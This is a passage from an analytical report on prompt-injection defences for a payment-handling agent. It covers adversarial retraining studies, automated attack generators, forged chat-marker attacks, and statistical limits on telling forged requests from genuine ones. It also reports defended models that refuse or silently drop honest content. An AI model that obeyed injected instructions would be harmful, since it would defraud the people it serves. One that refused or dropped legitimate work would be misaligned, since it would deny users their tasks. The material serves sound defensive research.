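A task-drift probe would also have little to detect, because updating bank details is part of the task the clerk assigned. A probe for injected instructions might react to the request for a change, but it would react the same way to an identical e-mail from an honest supplier, because the activations can't contain evidence that isn't in the input. The company could use these alarms to require the clerk to phone the supplier about every change of bank details, but ordinary software could trigger the same call whenever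 the agent tries to edit an account number.

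## What retraining removes and what it leaves

Adversarial training changes how the model reads a forged message, whereas a detector only flags the message. Developers collect attacks that work on the model and adjust its weights so that it finishes the user's task despite them. This has sharply lowered attack success rates in published tests. Whether it also protects against attacks that nobody collected depends on what the model learned from the examples, which a high training score doesn't show.

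### What the training rewards

A typical training example contains the user's task, the attacker's task, and an injected text that got the original model to carry out the attacker's task. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to train on such examples.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer first runs the original model without the injection and records its actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. The developer then adds the injection to the context and adjusts the weights to make the same actions likely, by minimising

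−Σₜ log P(*a*ₜ | *H*′ₜ)

where *H*′ₜ is the context at step *t*, including the injection. The model learns to act as if nobody had tampered with the text.

In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own actions, and training makes the high-scoring runs more likely. The score for an attacked run is

*r* = *U* × (1 − *A*)

Here *U* is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task, and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. A refusal scores 0 because the user asked for something legitimate and didn't get it. Developers also include examples without attacks, where the score is *U*.

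Developers can also train a model on pairs of answers to the same input, making the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds such pairs from two conflicting text-processing instructions. It produces each answer by running a program, so nobody has to judge which instruction an answer follows.

All of these methods reward the model for what it does, regardless of why it does it. The accounts agent could score well by learning to identify who wrote each passage, so that it never mistakes an outsider's e-mail for the clerk's request. It could also memorise what the training attacks look like, which would protect it against close imitations but not against a forgery in a new style. Or it could learn to ignore outside text that sounds like an instruction, which would stop many new forgeries but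 also make it ignore honest suppliers' requests. Testing the agent on unfamiliar attacks can reveal memorisation, and testing it on harmless instructions can show whether it ignores legitimate ones too.

### IH-Challenge

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a training set that OpenAI released in March 2026 to teach the instruction hierarchy without rewarding such shortcuts. They define the hierarchy precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, starting with the highest rank. Then

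*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one, and ignores it if it can't.

Each training task has a higher-ranked instruction that is easy to follow, such as to reply in valid JSON or to keep a PIN secret. A separate model without safety training writes a lower-ranked message designed to make the trained model break that instruction. It revises the message based on the replies from the current version of the trained model, up to a fixed number of attempts, so the attacks become harder to resist as the trained model improves. Guo and colleagues used a short Python program, rather than a language model, to check whether each reply obeyed the higher-ranked instruction, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

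Some of the tasks penalize the model for refusing harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the higher-ranked message describes as not confidential. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. The model had apparently learned to refuse anything that resembled an attack. A developer who measured only robustness would have preferred that version.

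The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on the full set.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks in which human red-teamers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Individual attempts by those red-teamers that succeeded | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, resisted | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test, resisted | 88% | 91% |
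| Conflicts between system and developer messages, handled correctly | 86% | 86% |
| Replies preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |

The result for human red-teamers is the most persuasive, because these 127 people could revise their attacks and usually competed for a $510 bounty. The improvement on prompt injections is also encouraging. The training conflicts involved things like formats and secret words rather than e-mail or payments, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of attacks. It also resisted forged system messages better after training, although the researchers had kept that kind of attack out of the training data.

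Retraining did not remove all the weaknesses. When Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the finished GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and kept rising. Using a second model to check the replies slowed the rise.

Under Guo and colleagues' definition, the accounts agent in case B should make the change, because new bank details don't conflict with the clerk's request.

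### Training against one kind of forgery

Edelman and colleagues chose weights by hand to prove that a two-layer network can identify speakers. They also trained networks of about that size from scratch to see which cues the networks would learn to use.

The artificial training text contained user and tool messages made of random words, drawn with different frequencies so that each type had a recognisable style. The assistant's word frequencies also depended on whether it was replying to a user or a tool. Predicting its next word therefore required identifying whether the previous message came from a user or a tool.

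The researchers trained the networks in three phases meant to resemble the training of a real language model:

- In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers between messages. The other 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens, which correctly named the speakers.
- In instruction tuning, every message had real special tokens and a correct label.
- In adversarial training, half the conversations also contained messages in the wrong style, such as a tool message with a user's word frequencies. The correct reply still depended on the label.

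They then tested the networks with messages in the wrong style, with imitation markers, and with both.

| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Correct | Correct |
| Wrong style | Fooled | Correct |
| Imitation markers, style unchanged | Correct | Fooled |
| Imitation markers and wrong style | Fooled | Still mostly fooled |

After instruction tuning, the network identified the speaker from nearby words. Adversarial training made it use the latest speaker label at the start of a message instead, but it treated imitation labels the same as real ones. The fix for one attack therefore made the network vulnerable to another that it had previously resisted. The network had learned to rely on imitation labels during pretraining, and neither later phase included any, so neither trained it to stop.

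A toy network can't show how often this happens in practice. Real messages have meaning as well as style, and developers can add imitation markers to their training data. Edelman and colleagues therefore ran a related test on Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized open-weight model. They fine-tuned one copy against misleading content and another against forged formatting, then asked each who had sent a given passage. None of the test attacks appeared in the training data. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

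| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against forged formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of six other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each retrained copy resisted new attacks of the kind it had trained on, so neither had just memorised the examples. But training against forged formatting gave no protection against misleading content, and training against misleading content helped with only some forged formats. It did not help against imitations of Qwen's own format, which an attacker would probably try first.

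A model that relied only on real special tokens would have passed every test. The copy trained against forged formatting may have learned to ignore anything that looks like an imitation marker and then judge by the wording. The experiment doesn't show whether training on both kinds of attack would have taught the model to rely only on the real tokens. It also tested only the models' answers about who was speaking, not what an agent would do.

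### A larger collection of attacks

Red-teaming supplies the attacks for retraining, but a tool that finds more of them may not make the model safer. In a comparison by He, Wang and colleagues, reported by Help Net Security, PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on Qwen3-4B and RL-Hammer found 4,282. PISmith's attacks worked in 68.75% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer's in 33.39%.

The researchers retrained the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. One was a fixed attack that imitated chat formatting. The other two were search programs that could revise their attacks about 250 times per task. They repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most effective of the three attacks succeeded on. The last column is for a third collection, from the researchers'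 own system, PIPETTE.

| Model and training method | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 8 | 6 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, which is weak evidence that the size of a collection matters little. Only the first comparison shows a large gap. In the others, the gap is one or two tasks. Even a gap as wide as 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two retrained models were equally vulnerable and the results were independent. The researchers also chose tasks in which simple attacks worked on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so these counts don't estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

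He, Wang and colleagues suspect that PISmith's reuse of techniques explains part of the gap. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, observes that most earlier tools optimise success and leave variety implicit. PIPETTE rewards variety directly. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and the system compares that description with the techniques it has already found. The attacking model then receives an extra reward of

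*A* × (1 − *E*)

where *A* is 1 if the attack succeeds and *E*, between 0 and 1, measures how fully the known techniques explain it. Repeating a known technique in new words earns almost nothing extra.

PIPETTE's attacks produced the strongest defence in all four set-ups. But its collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B, so the improvement can't be credited to variety alone.

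Supervised fine-tuning gave lower attack counts than reinforcement learning for both models and all three collections. However, it also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.1-8B finished, from 40.2% before retraining to between 15.5% and 29.9% afterward, depending on the collection. Some of the model's apparent resistance may therefore come from completing fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

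### PIPETTE's own defence

PIPETTE also includes a training method meant to avoid this loss. Before acting, the agent has to check whether the latest tool output contains an instruction or an attempt to redirect the agent, and whether each planned action serves a goal that the user authorised. Outside text may supply information for those goals but can't add new goals.

The training also gives feedback on individual tokens. The single score *r* is 0 both for an agent that obeys the attacker and for one that gives up halfway, so it can't show the model which part of a run went wrong. During training, however, the developer knows exactly where the injection is. For each token *y* that the model produces, PIPETTE computes

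log [ P(*y* | context, told to ignore the injection) / P(*y* | context, told to follow it) ]

A positive value means the token fits an agent that is ignoring the attack, so training makes that token more likely. Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks when retrained with this extra signal, compared with 60.82% when retrained without it and 61.86% before any retraining.

On 420 pairs of user and attacker tasks, the full method reduced the success rate of fixed attacks that forge chat formatting from 46.19% to 1.43% for Qwen3-4B and from 46.43% to 4.05% for gpt-oss-20b. Against the stronger of the two search programs, it reduced the attack success rate on the 40 selected tasks from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% for gpt-oss-20b.

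That 10% is four tasks in which a persistent path remained, and a better attacker would probably find more. The search programs used a language model with only 4 billion parameters to write their attacks. Against MetaSecAlign, an earlier trained defence, the stronger program succeeded in 12.5% of tasks, while Nasr and colleagues had reached 96%. The two studies used different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests this attacker was far from the strongest available. PIPETTE also collected its training attacks from the original model and never repeated the search on the retrained one. He, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single round can't find weaknesses that the retraining itself introduces, as it did in the toy network.

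In case B, the agent could pass both of PIPETTE's checks and still make the change, because the e-mail may contain no instruction and the false account number is information for a goal the clerk authorised.

### Content that the agent drops

An attack fails whether the agent treats the injected text as ordinary data or ignores it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes these two cases. In one example, the model has to list every university named in a document, and someone has inserted a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has executed the injected text. A model that includes Stanford in the list has processed the text as data, and one that lists only the other universities has ignored it.

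The test has 1,168 such examples, covering translation, editing, counting and extraction. Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of examples in which the model does not execute the text, and fidelity as the share in which the model does not ignore the text. Across 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting, none scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, at 96.5%, but its security was 47.8%. With MetaSecAlign's training, its security rose to 99.3% and its fidelity fell to 71.0%.

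Defences with similar security can differ greatly in fidelity. The next table shows results on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B for MetaSecAlign and for DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially trained tokens to the input. The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can both translate a question and answer it, and some outputs fit no category.

| Defence | Executed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
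| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| MetaSecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

These defences would score almost the same on a test that counted only successful attacks. But DefensiveTokens made the model ignore more than half of the inserted passages, and a translator that silently drops sentences is not very useful. An accounts agent that did the same might skip an honest supplier's request because it was phrased as an order.

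Part of this loss comes from what the training rewarded. MetaSecAlign learned from pairs in which the better answer followed the user's instruction and the worse one followed the injected text. These pairs did not teach it to keep the injected text as data when the task needed it. Hermon and colleagues trained it further on 2,894 pairs that ranked processing above ignoring, and ignoring above executing. On editing tasks, which this training excluded, the model went from processing 43.2% of passages to 80.6%, while still executing around 1%. A better training objective can recover much of the lost fidelity without a measurable loss of security. That result covers only fixed attacks, and an adaptive attacker might still exploit a model that attends more to outside text.

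Hermon and colleagues also ran 252 scenarios with the inserted text in the output of an agent's tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never carried out the attacker's action, but their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%. The undefended Llama models were much less secure and had even lower fidelity, at 40.9% and 44.0%. A more secure model can therefore also have higher fidelity than a different, less secure one, although MetaSecAlign's training lowered fidelity for both Llama models.

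How much content an agent should be willing to drop depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a passage has probability α of being malicious. Acting on malicious text costs *C*ₛ, and dropping honest text costs *C*ₕ. Processing the passage then has an expected cost of α*C*ₛ, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α)*C*ₕ. Dropping is cheaper when

α > *C*ₕ / (*C*ₕ + *C*ₛ)

In case B, suppose that one in 1,000 notices of new bank details is false, and that the false ones read exactly like the genuine ones. Every notice then has an α of 0.1%. If a fraud costs $10,000 and holding up a genuine notice costs $50, the threshold is about 0.5%, so the agent should process every notice. If a fraud costs $100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.05%, so the agent should hold every notice. Retraining can teach the agent either policy, but not how to tell false notices from genuine ones by reading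 them.

### What retraining can close

The case for retraining is much stronger for forged sources. Even where some attacks still work, retraining means attackers need more attempts. In OpenAI's test with human red-teamers, the success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need an average of about 250 to succeed once, up from 67. Because retraining changes the model itself, it can also protect an agent whose host has no detector. He, Wang and colleagues found that it added little or nothing to the running time.

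Retraining may also stop whole classes of forgery from working. The copy of Qwen3.5-27B trained on four kinds of forged formatting recognised seven other kinds without error, and its accuracy on ordinary conversations stayed at 100%. In Edelman and colleagues' two-layer construction, a network that relies on imitation markers makes errors once the training data includes them, so training can push η, the weight on those markers, towards zero. Adding messages in the wrong style penalises reliance on wording in the same way. With both in the data, the real special tokens would be the only one of these cues that is always correct.

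A large model could still learn to distrust a long list of imitations rather than to trust only the real tokens. To find out which it had learned, a developer would have to train it on both kinds of forgery, then have adaptive attackers invent formats and styles unlike any in the training data. A model that trusted only the real tokens would still identify the speaker, because the attackers could change everything in the message except its real label.

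## What a proof of persistence would have to show

An attack that has defeated many retrained models might still fail against the next one. To prove that a path is persistent, someone would have to show that it stays open in every model that retraining could produce, including those nobody has trained. The claim "Nobody can ever fix prompt injection" is too vague to prove, because whether it is true depends on what work the agent must still do, what the attacker can write, and what the company checks before money leaves its account.

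### What the claim has to specify

A proof covers only the class of models and fixes it names. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) limits its impossibility theorem to models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal pathway and choose their actions from the result. It excludes models that encode untrusted text separately, models with built-in limits on what that text can influence, and systems in which an outside program authorises actions. The theorem would no longer apply to the accounts agent's payments if the company had such a program authorise them.

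The claim therefore has to include outside checks. If the company's bank refuses payments when the account holder's name doesn't match the supplier's, the model may get case B wrong as often as before, but the criminal will get less money.

The claim also has to state what the attacker can write. Assuming outsiders can insert real special tokens would make it easy to prove that case A can't be fixed, but the proof wouldn't apply to hosts that prevent this. Proofs of safety can fail by assuming an attacker who is too weak. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a model's vulnerability is at most one minus its robustness, but only for attacks that change the input slightly. Prompt injections change the input more than that, so the paper proposes a formula fitted to data for them.

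A proof must also define harm, because an agent may resist crude sabotage and still make a small but harmful change. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives the example of a workshop announcement in which an injection might change only the starting time, or add someone's private phone number, and leave the rest correct. Testing many attacks whose goals are far from the user's task doesn't show that the agent would resist attacks like these.

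Finishing the user's task also doesn't show that the agent was safe. *SecPO* (2026), which presents an adversarial training method, reports 140 attacks that still succeeded against its retrained model on one benchmark. In 75 of them, the agent also did what the user had asked. In case B, whether the change of account number is harmful depends on whether the supplier or the criminal owns the account, and the text can be the same either way.

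An agent that refuses every request is immune to injection, so a proof has to include a requirement for how much legitimate work the agent must still do. That requirement must apply to the kind of request the attacker imitates. If changes of bank details make up 2% of the accounts agent's work, the agent could refuse all of them and still finish 98% of its tasks.

Finally, the proof has to specify how much effort the attack takes, because an attack that nobody can find is no threat. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) measures this effort as the average number of prompts needed, about 1/*p* for an attack that succeeds with probability *p*. The attack may also require other work. In case B, the criminal first has to break into a mailbox.

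### Three claims about retraining

"The attack survives retraining" can still mean three different things. Let *M* be a retrained model that still does the required work, and let *x* be an input the attacker can write.

- A universal attack exists if one input *x* defeats every *M*.
- Every model has a weakness if, for each *M*, some *x* defeats it. Different models may need different inputs.
- A training procedure leaves affordable weaknesses if, for every *M* it can produce, the attacker can find a working *x* within a stated budget.

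The claim that a universal attack exists is stronger than the claim that every model has a weakness, because the weaknesses could differ from model to model. Suppose that each retrained model had its own secret password of 128 random bits and obeyed any e-mail containing it. Every model would have a weakness, but no e-mail of ordinary length could contain all the passwords. Exploiting even one model would also be impractical for an attacker who had to guess its password, because that would take more than 10³⁸ attempts on average.

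A developer can refute a proposed universal attack by training one useful model that resists it. To refute the claim that every model has a weakness, the developer needs a useful model that resists every input, and a proof that it does. A developer who can do neither might still find a training procedure that leaves only weaknesses that are too hard to find.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns weaknesses that an attacker can find with realistic effort. *SecPO* reports that its training cut attack success rates about tenfold and made the remaining attacks on Qwen3.6-27B harder to find. The attacks that still worked resembled social engineering. This shows that one procedure left some such weaknesses in one model, and another procedure might leave fewer or none.

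A proof that nobody can guarantee a model's safety need not show that the model has a weakness. One step in the argument of Pant and colleagues is that correct behaviour on a finite set of training inputs doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on all other inputs. A model might still behave correctly on all those other inputs.

### A limit on every model

For case B, a short calculation gives a much stronger result. The inequalities come from statistics texts that don't discuss AI agents. Their application to the accounts agent is original to this report, and the percentages are invented for illustration.

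Let *x* now be the whole context the agent reads before it decides. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability of that context when the authorisation is genuine, and *F*(*x*) its probability when the authorisation is forged. In case B, "forged" means that the criminal sent the notice without the supplier's authority, even though the address is real. Let π(*x*) be the chance that the agent complies after reading *x*, which can be any number from 0 to 1 because a model may respond differently to the same context on different runs.

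The agent then honours a share E_G[π] = Σ *G*(*x*)π(*x*) of genuine requests and obeys a share E_F[π] = Σ *F*(*x*)π(*x*) of forged ones. The difference is

E_G[π] − E_F[π] = Σ (*G*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)) π(*x*)

Contexts that are more likely under *F* than under *G* can only lower this sum, so leaving them out can't make it smaller. For the remaining contexts, π(*x*) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 can't make the sum smaller either. This gives

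E_G[π] − E_F[π] ≤ Σ (*G*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)), summed only over contexts where *G*(*x*) > *F*(*x*)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between *G* and *F*, or TV(*G*, *F*). *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024* (Bates and Tecchio, 2024) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For two bell curves of the same width, it is 0.38 if their centres are one standard deviation apart and 0.87 if they are three apart.

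Rearranging gives a lower limit on the attacker's success:

E_F[π] ≥ E_G[π] − TV(*G*, *F*)

If the agent obeys 95% of genuine requests and the distance is 0.10, it obeys at least 85% of forged ones. This calculation does not depend on how the agent works, so the limit applies to models of any size, trained by any method.

A small example shows that an agent can reach this limit exactly. Suppose notices of new bank details come in three kinds, and within each kind nothing distinguishes genuine notices from false ones.

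| Kind of notice | Share of genuine notices | Share of false notices |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 60% | 50% |
| Informal | 35% | 35% |
| Urgent | 5% | 15% |

Formal notices are the only kind more common among genuine notices than false ones, by ten percentage points, so the distance is 0.10. An agent that refuses only urgent notices obeys 95% of the genuine ones and 85% of the false ones. If it also refused informal notices, it would obey only 50% of the false ones, but only 60% of the genuine ones.

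Bates and Tecchio prove the same inequality in another form. When a test decides which of two distributions a sample came from, its two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV. The agent's errors are refusing a genuine notice (5%) and obeying a false one (85%), which add up to 90%. The lecture notes also explain the limit in terms of pairs. At a distance of 0.10, genuine notices can be paired with false ones so that the two notices are identical in 90% of pairs. The agent reads the same text in both, so it must comply with both equally often.

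The attacker can choose *F* before the developer starts retraining, and the limit still applies to every model that honours enough genuine requests. The attack is therefore universal, except that it needs a varied supply of e-mails instead of one fixed text. If criminals always sent the same e-mail, a developer could train the agent to refuse it and still honour almost all genuine requests. *F* would then put all its probability on a context that is very rare under *G*, and the distance would be close to 1.

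Once the criminal controls the mailbox, an attack with a success rate of 85% needs an average of only about 1.2 independent attempts to succeed.

### Why reading the activations does not help

A probe might seem to get around the limit, because it reads thousands of numbers for every token instead of the text alone. But the model computes those numbers from the context. Call this computation *T*, so that *T*(*x*) is the full set of activations for context *x*. Suppose that a probe raises an alarm for certain activations. Some set of contexts produces those activations, and the probabilities of that set under *G* and *F* differ by at most TV(*G*, *F*). The same goes for anything else a developer could measure in the activations, so

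TV(*T*(*G*), *T*(*F*)) ≤ TV(*G*, *F*)

where *T*(*G*) and *T*(*F*) are the distributions of activations for genuine and forged requests. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Luccioli (2025), in *Information theory in Lean*, explains as the rule that processing data can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove a general version that also allows random steps, such as sampling a model's output.

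A longer chain of reasoning doesn't help either, nor does a second model that reviews the same e-mail. Together with the agent, they form one procedure that turns a context into a decision, so π(*x*) can describe that procedure just as it describes a single model. The model's general knowledge of fraud is in its weights, so it is already part of *T*. That knowledge can help the agent use the evidence in an e-mail better, but it contains no information about who sent that e-mail.

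A tool that looks up the owner of a bank account is different, because its answer may depend on whether the notice is genuine. The answer becomes part of *x*, so the distance has to be recalculated.

Probes can still be useful when a model fails to use evidence that it has, as happens in case A.

### Case A: the limit is empty

In case A, *G* is the distribution of contexts in which the clerk asks for a payment, and *F* is the distribution of contexts in which an outsider's e-mail imitates that request. The clerk's request follows a real user marker, and the outsider's follows a real tool marker. Outsiders can't insert special tokens, so no context can occur under both distributions, and the distance between them is 1. For an agent that honours 95% of genuine requests, the inequality then gives a lower bound of −5% on the share of forged requests it obeys, which every agent meets.

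This result depends on comparing whole contexts. The word "pay" is the same whoever types it, so a calculation based on single words would find a large overlap between the clerk's messages and the outsider's. It would suggest a limit that doesn't exist, because the model can also use the marker in front of the message.

The result also depends on how the host handles its markers. Pant and colleagues count special tokens among the markers an attacker can forge. That is true if the host writes its markers as ordinary text or converts a typed imitation into the real token. The forged context could then match a genuine one, and case A would be as hard as case B. According to Edelman and colleagues, modern chat formats prevent this.

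The two-layer network of Edelman and colleagues, which needs only 12 numbers per token, disproves the claim that every model must confuse speakers in their simplified format. But the network only identifies speakers, so it doesn't disprove the claim for useful agents.

A proof of persistence in case A would therefore have to be about learning. It could show that a model can't do an agent's work while keeping track of the real markers, although nothing in the construction suggests that the two conflict. Or it could show that a particular training procedure never teaches the right rule. The experiments in which retraining against one kind of forgery left the model open to another are evidence about particular procedures, which a developer can change.

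### Case B: the contexts can be nearly identical

The criminal in case B has the supplier's old letters, invoice numbers and contacts from the mailbox. The criminal can copy an earlier notice and change the account number, or wait for the supplier to write a new notice and alter it before it goes out. The account number might then be the only clue in the text. If criminals used the same banks as honest suppliers, in the same proportions, the distance would be close to 0. The agent would then obey false notices about as often as genuine ones, and no retraining could change this while the agent had to act on such mail unaided.

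How small the distance is in practice depends on how criminals behave, and this would be the hardest premise of a proof to establish. Real frauds may leave traces. For example, criminals may prefer banks where it is easy to open an account under a false name.

A working detector can show that the distance is large. If it flags a share *d* of false notices and a share *f* of genuine ones, the distance is at least *d* − *f*. For example, if it flags 40% of false notices and 5% of genuine ones, the distance is at least 0.35. An agent that refused only the notices this detector flagged would obey 95% of genuine notices and 60% of false ones.

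A detector's failure doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better detector might exist. In case A the distance is 1, and many models still fail to tell the clerk from the outsider. To prove that the distance is small, someone has to describe a way of writing false notices that the criminal could use, and show that those notices closely match genuine ones.

The attacker chooses how to write the notices, so the relevant number is the smallest distance the attacker can achieve. Pant and colleagues write this distance as δ*ₙ(*B*), for an attacker with computing budget *B* who writes *n* tokens. They expect it to fall as the budget grows, but they call this an empirical expectation and don't prove it.

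### Ways around the limit

If an agent refuses every change of bank details, it honours no genuine notices, so the limit doesn't force it to obey any false ones. An agent that refuses only some changes is still constrained. At a distance of 0.10, it can honour at most 11% of genuine notices if it obeys no more than 1% of false ones. The company could have the agent pass every notice to the clerk, but a clerk who only reads the same e-mail faces the same limit.

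The clerk, or the agent itself, could phone the supplier on a number the company already had. Suppose suppliers confirm 98% of genuine notices, because sometimes nobody answers, and mistakenly confirm 1% of false ones. An agent that acts only on confirmed notices would then act on the same percentages of each. The e-mails are as alike as before, but the distance between the two situations, including the result of the call, is now at least 0.97. If the criminal could also answer the supplier's phone, the call might add nothing.

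A digital signature, which the supplier computes from the notice with a secret key, also adds evidence. Suppose every genuine notice has a valid signature, the criminal can forge one with probability ε, and the notices are otherwise identical. Only false notices with failed forgeries can be told apart from genuine ones, so the distance is 1 − ε. For an agent that honours 95% of genuine notices, the general limit is ε − 5%. When ε is below 5%, this limit is negative and places no constraint on the agent.

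A direct calculation gives a sharper result. A false notice with a valid signature looks exactly like a genuine one, so the agent obeys it just as often, and

E_F[π] ≥ ε E_G[π]

If ε is one in a million, and the agent refuses everything without a valid signature, the criminal needs about a million attempts on average. Every useful agent of this kind would still have a weakness, but exploiting it might take too many attempts to be practical. This depends on where the supplier keeps its key. If the criminal gets the key along with the mailbox, ε is 1 and the signature gives no protection.

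Clues that the criminal copies imperfectly also weaken the case for persistence. Suppose that each clue, such as the greeting or the time of sending, looks right in 70% of genuine notices and 30% of false ones, independently of the other clues. The table assumes an agent that has to obey 95% of genuine notices. Its third column gives the limit from the inequality, and the last column gives the lowest share of false notices that any such agent could obey. The agent reaches that share by refusing the notices with the fewest right-looking clues until it has refused 5% of the genuine ones.

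| Independent clues | TV | False notices obeyed, limit from TV | False notices obeyed by the best possible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 55% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 55% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 38% | 60% |
| 11 | 0.84 | 11% | 14% |
| 21 | 0.95 | 0.3% | 1.6% |

A second clue doesn't increase the total variation distance, because two equally reliable clues either agree, in which case one would have been enough, or cancel out. Polyanskiy and Wu call this "getting stuck". But the second clue still helps this agent, which can now choose to refuse only the notices where both clues look wrong. The distance sets a minimum for the sum of the two error rates, so it can greatly understate how many false notices an agent must obey when it may refuse very few genuine ones.

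With many independent clues, the overlap between genuine and false notices shrinks fast. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* includes a proof that

1 − TV ≤ exp(−*C*)

where *C* is the Chernoff information, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For independent clues the values of *C* add up. Each clue in the example contributes about 0.087, so after *n* clues the overlap is at most about 0.92ⁿ. A criminal who leaves enough independent traces can therefore be caught by reading alone, provided that the agent learns to combine them.

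The weak point of this escape is that it needs the clues to be independent. A criminal who copies an old notice gets the greeting, the layout and the invoice number right at once, so twenty such clues may be little better than one for telling a real notice from a fake. A clue that the criminal copies perfectly doesn't help at all. The company would need clues that the mailbox doesn't contain.

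## Published impossibility results and their assumptions

The limit from total variation distance does not settle case A. Several published theorems seem to go further and rule out complete protection for whole classes of models or filters. How far they apply to a retrained accounts agent depends on their assumptions, some of which fail when the host prevents outsiders from writing special tokens.

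### Decisions that change with the wording

Pant and colleagues make the broadest claim, that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal pathway. They compare these models to computers that keep programs and data in the same memory, where attackers could run data as code. Engineers took about three decades to contain that weakness with layered defences.

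The theorem concerns a property called semantic-faithful control. Let *s* be the trusted text in the context and *u* the untrusted text, and let *C*(*s*, *u*) be the probabilities of the model's control decisions, such as refusing, calling a tool or writing to memory. If *u* and *u*′ have the same meaning, the property requires

*C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u*′)

The accounts agent may treat an invoice differently from a newsletter, but it must treat two wordings of the same invoice alike. Real models have violated this requirement. Pant and colleagues cite a 2023 attack in which models that had refused harmful requests complied after researchers added meaningless strings to the requests.

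Their proof starts with how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representation of it. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible classifier has an error rate of

½(1 − TV(*P*ₜ, *P*ᵤ))

where *P*ₜ and *P*ᵤ are the distributions of the representation for trusted and untrusted text. At a distance of 0.9, the classifier is wrong 5% of the time. It is never wrong only if the distributions don't overlap.

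The representations of instructions and user input overlap for single tokens that the model has not yet processed, because the word "pay" starts out as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. In a comparison using three models' vocabularies, 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. But the agent makes its decisions many layers later, when each token's activations also reflect earlier tokens, including the role markers. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap persists in those later layers. They argue that without it the model couldn't process user input in the same space as instructions. The two-layer network of Edelman and colleagues is a counterexample, although it also starts from the same numbers for every speaker.

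Pant and colleagues also ran 300 texts of each kind through Llama 3.1 8B and measured the distance between the two sets of activations using maximum mean discrepancy. The distance was 0.61 at the first layer they checked, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. They interpret this as substantial overlap at every layer. However, two sets of points can lie close together without sharing any, so a moderate value doesn't show that they overlap. The researchers also averaged the activations over each text, which hides differences between individual tokens.

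The next part of the proof concerns attention. When the model is about to choose an action, an attention layer computes a weighted sum over the earlier tokens:

*h* = Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ (trusted tokens) + Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ (untrusted tokens)

Here *v*ⱼ is the information from token *j*, and *a*ⱼ is the weight it gets. If any untrusted token has a positive weight, untrusted text enters the calculation behind the decision. This is also true of a perfectly safe agent, which couldn't pay the right invoice unless the supplier's e-mail influenced it.

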